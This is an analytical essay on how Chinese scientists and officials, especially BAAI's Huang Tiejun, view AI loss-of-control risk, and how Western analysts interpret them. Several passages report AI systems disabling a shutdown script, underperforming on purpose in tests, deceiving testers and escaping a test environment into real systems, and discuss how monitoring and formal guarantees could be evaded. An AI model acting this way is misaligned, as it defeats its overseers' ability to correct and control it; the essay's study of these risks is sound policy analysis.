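Huang's second claim in that interview matters more for safety than his first. Asked whether a technology can be rigorous if nobody understands its principles, he replied that understanding should not be a prerequisite for building it. He noted that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature. He argued that scientists can study the laws of artificial intelligence only once it exists, and that if they wait for a complete theory, they may still not have built it in 300 years. He said he used to want the theory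 first too, "but eventually I liberated myself from it."

This is a strong argument about how invention works. It is also relevant to safety researchers, who learned much of what they know about the inside of language models by examining existing ones. But in their 2021 paper, Huang and co-authors wanted interpretable models for a different reason, so that people could check what goal a system was pursuing. A system can work very well and still fail that check. The Wright brothers proved that people could build an aeroplane without a full theory of flight, but not that it was safe to carry passengers, and their aeroplane had no goals of its own.

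Huang's account of recent history makes the older worry more pressing. He said that before 2018, designers controlled every piece of a system's logic "almost like gods". Since then, he said, they have trained models on data and let intelligence emerge, much as life evolved on Earth, and the interactions inside remain unclear. This is a fair description of how developers lost the ability to check a system by reading its design. Huang concluded that the priority now is engineering and scaling, and that future researchers will uncover the principles. The 2021 paper recommended that interpretability research continue during development. The two views are compatible only if someone ensures that understanding catches up before the systems become dangerous, and Huang did not suggest how to do this.

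Huang's view conflicts more sharply with Yao's. A theoretical guarantee needs an exact statement of what the system must do and a proof that it will do it. Huang said that intelligence cannot be reduced to a few rules or formulas, and that any finite measurement shows only a small part of it. If he is right, it may never be possible to prove that a whole model will behave well, and benchmarks cannot replace such a proof. Engineers might still prove things about the ordinary software around a model, for example that it prevents the model from opening certain files or sending a payment without a person's approval. Such a guarantee would be useful, but it would hold only while the model had no other way to get the same result, such as persuading someone to do it.

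### Agents and self-improvement at the 2026 conference

*Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu Sitong, 2026) reports that the eighth conference, on 12 and 13 June 2026, had 25 seminars and about 200 talks and dialogues. Its main subjects were world models and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The number of forums on agents rose from one to three, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕* (2026) ("The 2026 conference closes"). BAAI also launched four agents of its own, including one that identifies harmful proteins, a small example of the shields Huang had asked for.

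Whitfield Diffie, a foreign guest who won the Turing Award for his work on cryptography, raised safety in the opening session. He argued that methods based on feedback and correction work poorly. He preferred formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, and he expected AI to do much of the proving, as Max Tegmark had in 2023. Such proofs would provide the guarantees that Yao found missing, at least where people can write the specification. Reporters differed on what Diffie predicted for 2050. According to Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026), a report on BAAI's product launches, he expected machine intelligence to surpass humans and rule the world by then. In Liu Sitong's account, he expected machines to be doing everything and people to be unable to do without them, which is quite different from being ruled by them. Diffie was optimistic about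 relations between people and machines.

The phrase of the year among Chinese speakers was "AI self-evolution", meaning AI that helps to improve AI. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's language-model team, said at the opening panel that the best models were moving beyond carrying out clear instructions to designing measures of success and planning experiments. Luo said they still lagged behind top researchers mainly in asking valuable questions, and that this gap was shrinking. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua University compared this to the industrial revolution, whose advanced stage was machines that make machines. He thought AI making AI was just as inevitable, but said humans should still be the outermost driving force. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore was more cautious, saying that a weak AI cannot improve itself in isolation because it depends on feedback from outside users.

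The panel's subject was very close to the first of the Beijing red lines, which forbids self-improvement without explicit human approval. Liu Zhiyuan's condition is consistent with the spirit of that line, but a person who sets the overall purpose of a research programme has not approved each change that an AI makes to its successor, and the changes may come too fast for anyone to examine. The constraint An Bo described exists for now, and by his own account it is strongest while the AI is weak. Huang told reporters the next day that self-evolution was "feasible but not controllable", according to Zhidongxi's summary of the interview, though he was against exaggerating the danger. In 2015 he had listed the same ability among the reasons to look forward to a superbrain.

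### Huang and Wang Jian on living with AI

On the opening day Huang also talked for nearly 40 minutes with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. China Youth Daily reporter Jia (2026) gives the fullest account in *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* ("A dialogue on AI innovation and the future"). Agents such as OpenClaw had become popular that year, and the two men faced the question of how people could control the risks and ensure that AI benefits humanity.

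Huang answered that words like "control" and "ensure" are not realistic. He expected the future world to be a complex system of humans and a great many agents, where the important thing would be forming a new consensus and ways of working together rather than having complete control. He said that agents are black boxes, but so are humans, and that the two should find a way to coexist. Later he compared humans and AI to parents and their child, who have conflicts but cannot separate.

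Reports differ on how strong Huang's claim was. In Jia's version, he gave up on *complete* control, which few engineers would promise for any complicated system. Ren (2026), in *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* ("Humans and AI are parents and children"), reports him as saying that humans cannot possibly control AI or ensure that it benefits only them. Both versions go beyond his 2023 position that the debate could not end because people knew too little. He now treated part of the question as settled and proposed coexistence in place of control.

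His reasons are not very reassuring. People can live with others whose minds they cannot read because they have a shared biology, long experience of one another, and laws, and because no individual is vastly more capable than everybody else. A child grows up with most of these too, but an AI system may have none of them. Huang's 2021 paper made this point when it compared AGI to an employee who behaves well only while it is in the employee's interest. He suggested to the press that the two sides could coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and humans need food. But humans also need electricity, and they grow food on land that a power plant or data centre could occupy.

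Wang agreed with Huang about control and was more relaxed about it. He said that humans can certainly solve the problems they create, and that AI nobody can explain might be an opportunity to understand intelligence afresh. He also said that dogs have a far better sense of smell than people, and nobody has ever felt threatened by it. The comparison fits a machine that excels at one narrow task, but the conference was celebrating machines that plan and act across many. The reports differ again on how Wang responded to the image of parents and children. Ren writes that he did not entirely agree, while Jia presents his reply as an addition. Both report him saying that humans should not be too arrogant, and that people fear every new technology at first, as they once feared fire. Wang's priority was to make AI as cheap as paper and pens.

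Huang sounded very different the next day, when a reporter asked how robots would handle unpredictable situations. He said developers would never let machines act as they pleased. People could monitor a robot's perceptions, actions and changes of state from start to finish, he said, and could intervene at every step of its computation. Its intentions would be "completely transparent", and it would not develop deep-seated ideas such as attacking on its own initiative.

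Some of this fits with what Huang had told Wang. A company can log what one robot does and cut its power, even if nobody can steer a whole society of agents. But a black box does not have transparent intentions. A log of a robot's computations contains billions of numbers, and finding an intention in them requires knowing how to interpret the model. Huang's technical plans could make that harder. In the same interview, he explained that many current robots join separate models for vision, language and action, whereas he wants a single world model to handle perception and decisions. Engineers can inspect what separate models pass to one another, and a single model would give them fewer such places to look.

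## How Western analysts have read the statements

Foreign interest in these remarks is partly practical. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety. It holds that the United States must slow down before somebody builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China slows down too, and China won't. The claim that China won't slow down is partly a claim about what influential people in China believe, and analysts have disagreed about that since before the 2023 forum.

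### The sceptics

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early sceptical case. It appeared on 30 May, eleven days before the forum, so it was not a response to anything said there. The essay blames the Cold War's worst nuclear disaster, at Chernobyl, on a badly designed Soviet reactor and "authoritarian crisis bungling", and warns that Beijing's haste has invited disaster before. Its argument is about how the Chinese state handles dangerous technology, and would hold even if every AI scientist in Beijing were worried, because a government can ignore its scientists.

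At a House of Representatives hearing on 25 June 2025, a congressman asked Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down. "Absolutely," Mahnken replied, adding that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks. He gave no evidence for this suspicion, according to the hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025). Fox Business, in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race with China*, introduced the remark with its own broader claim that China "likely has no such fears".

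Mahnken was wrong about the conversation, because BAAI had held its forum two years earlier. Only the day before the hearing, the South China Morning Post had also reported a warning from Andrew Yao, which MIRI quotes, that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". But Mahnken's main worry was speed, and a country can discuss risks at length without slowing down. At the same hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a narrower problem that conference speeches cannot solve. He said American companies publish research on misbehaviour in their own models, but outsiders would not know if Chinese models behaved the same way.

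More recent sceptics have made the weaker claim that worry about AI is limited in China. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes high optimism among policymakers and the public. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That view is compatible with some concern, and the report notes that they have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic.

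### From scientists to officials

The main opposing case comes from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. His *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) argued that concern about extreme risks surfaced among elite scientists around 2020 and later gained some traction with senior officials. His evidence includes the BAAI forum and the 2021 paper that Huang Tiejun co-wrote. Sheehan explained that such ideas could reach Chinese officials because academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them when they develop policy, whereas technology executives dominate debates on AI policy in the United States. Gao Wen, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, sat on several such bodies and was then the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Gao therefore had access to the leaders, but this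 does not establish what he told them about AGI.

Sheehan was cautious about attributing motives. He noted that official calls for "controllable" AI had for years seemed to mean national control over the technology rather than control over what a system does. China also had reasons other than fear of AI to attend the Bletchley summit, since its officials worry about being excluded from international rule-making. Policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

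Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, traced the same process through to the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). BAAI helped to found the association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. The study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, and the BAAI Conference has a small part in it. At the conference's AI safety panel in June 2024, several Chinese speakers responded to Max Tegmark with enthusiasm for a Chinese safety institute. Singer and colleagues knew of no earlier sign that China might set one up.

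The analysts thought the experts behind the association were genuinely concerned about catastrophe, while the government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions. The association's design in 2025 fits that judgement. It appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 people. Its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

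A year later the association was at least discussing technical work. Yao opened its closed-door meeting in Shanghai in July 2026 by presenting his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing. He named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks from frontier AI, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The previous summer he had still attributed the argument about loss of control to others.

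The most hopeful reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence. Its memo collects remarks by Xi Jinping, ministers and scientists as signs that China would cooperate. MIRI chose the remarks for that purpose, so they show that such views exist near the top, but not how common they are.

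Sheehan now distinguishes the scientists' views from the leadership's. He told Thompson in September 2026 that Americans see every safety incident and mathematical breakthrough as a sign that AGI is approaching, and that China's political leaders have not reached that conclusion. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies pursue AGI more seriously than most people believe, and that they expect to rely on American work on alignment and security. If so, a Chinese laboratory could believe AGI is dangerous and still spend very little on making it safe.

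### The argument from Chinese audiences

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which the newsletter Logogram published in early 2026, replies to Mahnken by name and asks whether the scientists mean what they say. Its best argument is that someone who wanted to fool foreigners into thinking that China cared about safety would speak where foreigners could hear. Most of the statements in the essay are in Chinese and appeared on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. They would therefore work very poorly as foreign propaganda and would mainly affect opinion in China.

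This makes one bad motive unlikely but leaves others possible. According to the essay, some experts may comment on AI safety largely to join a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries", especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Money can also be a motive. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua scientist whom the essay also discusses, is chief scientist of a company that sells safeguards for AI systems. These doubts apply less to Huang, because his interest in the subject goes back to 2015.

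The 2023 forum had famous foreign speakers and English-language coverage, so speakers could use it to impress foreigners. A warning given there is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of what the speaker believed. Comparing it with what the same person told Chinese audiences gives better evidence. The doubts about control that Huang expressed at the forum match the 2021 paper, which was for domestic readers. In 2026 he told a Chinese audience that "control" was not a realistic word, a statement unlikely to have been meant to reassure foreigners.

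The comparison helps much less with Zhang Hongjiang and Yao. Zhang's known warnings appeared in an American magazine and in joint statements with foreign scientists. Yao spoke alongside Stuart Russell, through the international dialogues, and at Shanghai's World AI Conference, which has many foreign guests. Singer and colleagues report that at the 2024 conference he said people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Speaking so often to international audiences doesn't make Yao insincere, but it means the case for his sincerity has to rest on his persistence. Sheehan dates his public references to AI safety to around 2020, before the subject drew much international attention.

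The two most detailed favourable readings, the Logogram essay and the Carnegie study, may also not be fully independent. The essay's writer signs *Introducing Logogram* as Karson and is probably Karson Elmgren, who wrote the Carnegie study with two co-authors.

### Who speaks, and who translates

People who accept an invitation to a day-long forum on AI safety tend to care about it already. The Logogram essay has the same bias by design, because it covers three of the most vocal scientists. Less worried experts are easy to find. At the World AI Conference in 2024, Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Gao had signed the same 2021 paper as Huang, so even the people who signed it did not all share the same urgency.

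Sheehan, Singer and colleagues, and the Logogram essay drew on speeches, papers, official documents and interviews. A survey of randomly chosen Chinese AI researchers would be a much better guide to ordinary opinion among researchers. To be useful, it would have to be anonymous, define AGI and describe the dangers it asked about, because a question about *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, could collect answers about hackers.

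Counts of published research are a rough measure of how many Chinese scientists worry about AI risk. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and 11 research groups produced a substantial share of them. This is a small but real field. Many other scientists may worry about the risks without publishing on them.

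Politics limits what Chinese scientists can say. According to the Logogram essay, shrewd Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some repeat messages on instruction, but intellectuals have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. The leadership seems to have had no settled view on AI risk for some years. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that Western essays on the subject were freely accessible in China and widely covered by technology and finance outlets, and inferred that the state had no coherent account of transformative AI. An essay on US-China deterrence received less attention, perhaps because it was more sensitive.

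That freedom makes Huang's and Yao's earlier remarks more informative than similar ones would be now. Xi spoke publicly about loss of control in July 2026, and a Chinese scientist who has raised it since then may be expressing a fear or repeating the leader. Political limits also keep some concerns out of the statements. For example, a scientist who thought the state was the most likely to misuse AI could hardly say so at a BAAI conference.

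Several Western reports draw on Concordia AI's work, so they are not independent of one another. Concordia helped run the 2023 forum, supplied the only account of Huang's remarks there, and publishes regular English reports on AI safety in China. MIRI takes one of its quotations from a Concordia page. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* notes that Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse (Xie Minxi in Chinese), wrote an article for Time called "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." Concordia wants China and the West to cooperate on safety, which gives it reason to translate the most worried speakers first, though nothing suggests that it misquotes anyone.

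Translation can also produce opposite readings of a single document. The China Media Project thought the West had misread the companies' pledge of December 2024, while Singer and colleagues saw the pledge as a domestic version of international safety commitments, and so a victory for China's safety advocates. Sheehan used the surrounding text to address a similar problem in a major Party decision of July 2024, which called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appeared in a passage on public safety that also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. He concluded that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public and not politically unwelcome content, which the decision mentioned elsewhere.

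### BAAI's words and conduct

In 2023, Zhang Hongjiang promised more work on alignment, but BAAI produces little safety research, as the Logogram essay points out. The essay contrasts BAAI with Shanghai AI Lab, which it credits with much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. BAAI also doesn't seem to follow Huang's call for equal investment in safety.

Singer and colleagues are a little more favourable. They list BAAI among the members of CnAISDA that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, and mention that Singapore worked with it on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But they add that the quality and nature of the Chinese evaluations are sometimes unclear. Some check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, and others check whether it produces text that the Chinese government thinks harms the country's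 image. The American government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed foreign organisations, and this could discourage joint work with the academy.

BAAI has done more by bringing people together. It gave safety researchers a full day in 2023 and a panel in 2024, then helped found the association that speaks for China abroad. Hosting such discussions costs less than research and brings prestige whether or not the host shares the guests' fears, but it can still have results, as the 2024 panel suggests. The record is consistent with BAAI's leaders taking the risk seriously enough to want it discussed, while the institute spends most of its effort on building stronger AI.

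### Loss of control in official texts

Official Chinese texts have become more specific about control over the past five years. The table draws on Sheehan, Singer and colleagues, MIRI, and the last two texts themselves.

| Date | Text | Wording on control or safety |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee | AI should always be under human control |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | The same demand |
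| July 2024 | Decision of the Party's Third Plenum | A system to oversee AI *anquan* |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Measures "to forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | "Preventing loss of control" as a principle |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint |

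In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubted that China's leaders were worried about alignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech had suggested a wider meaning of control that included preserving human judgement and power. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) is more political, linking China's AI race to the need to preserve the Party's own control.

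TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, is harder to read that way, because it warns that models may deceive their testers, hide their abilities, refuse instructions, or acquire permissions and resources without authorisation. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose during tests, and broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also notes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that its development may outpace human control. The 2021 paper raised the same concerns, and the framework adds examples. The framework also calls innovation the first priority, and loss of control is one of many risks it lists. Another is the risk that foreign export controls pose to AI's supply chain.

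Qing Yuan (2026) is blunter in the *Qiushi* article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), warning that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. Two weeks later in *People's Daily*, Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, listed loss of control among AI's dangers, citing Xi's speech as his authority. The Party press has not been uniform, though. In June 2026, the day before that year's BAAI Conference opened, *Qiushi*'s website carried an article by Yang Jianlei (2026) from a sister journal. Yang called AI a "production tool" without consciousness and blamed panic about machines replacing people on a poor understanding of the technology.

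The appearance of "intelligence explosion" in both the 2021 paper and *Qiushi* does not prove that the BAAI speakers caused the change, because the scientists and the officials could have taken the idea from the same Western books. For example, Zhong Yan (2026) draws on Western sources in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website. Zhong retells Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, then cites Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk for the danger and Yann LeCun against it, but names no Chinese scientist. Zhong was responding to an American accident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and blamed it on the low priority that the United States gives to safety.

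China's own progress may also matter. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argued in the DigiChina collection that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, but that they have to address it now that the models are approaching the frontier if they want to lead internationally. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, similarly found that policy swings between control and growth as China's view of its own technological and economic position changes. Leaders may have taken some of their vocabulary from the scientists, with changes like these determining when they used it.

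Drafting records could provide stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between texts. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two cyberspace policy bodies as contributors to Framework 3.0 and refers to the others only as research institutes and companies, so it is unclear whether BAAI contributed. The best-documented link is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms and later joined CnAISDA's leadership. Two years after the norms, Xi's initiative repeated their demand for constant human control. That wording was already official almost two years before the BAAI forum, so it cannot have come from the forum.
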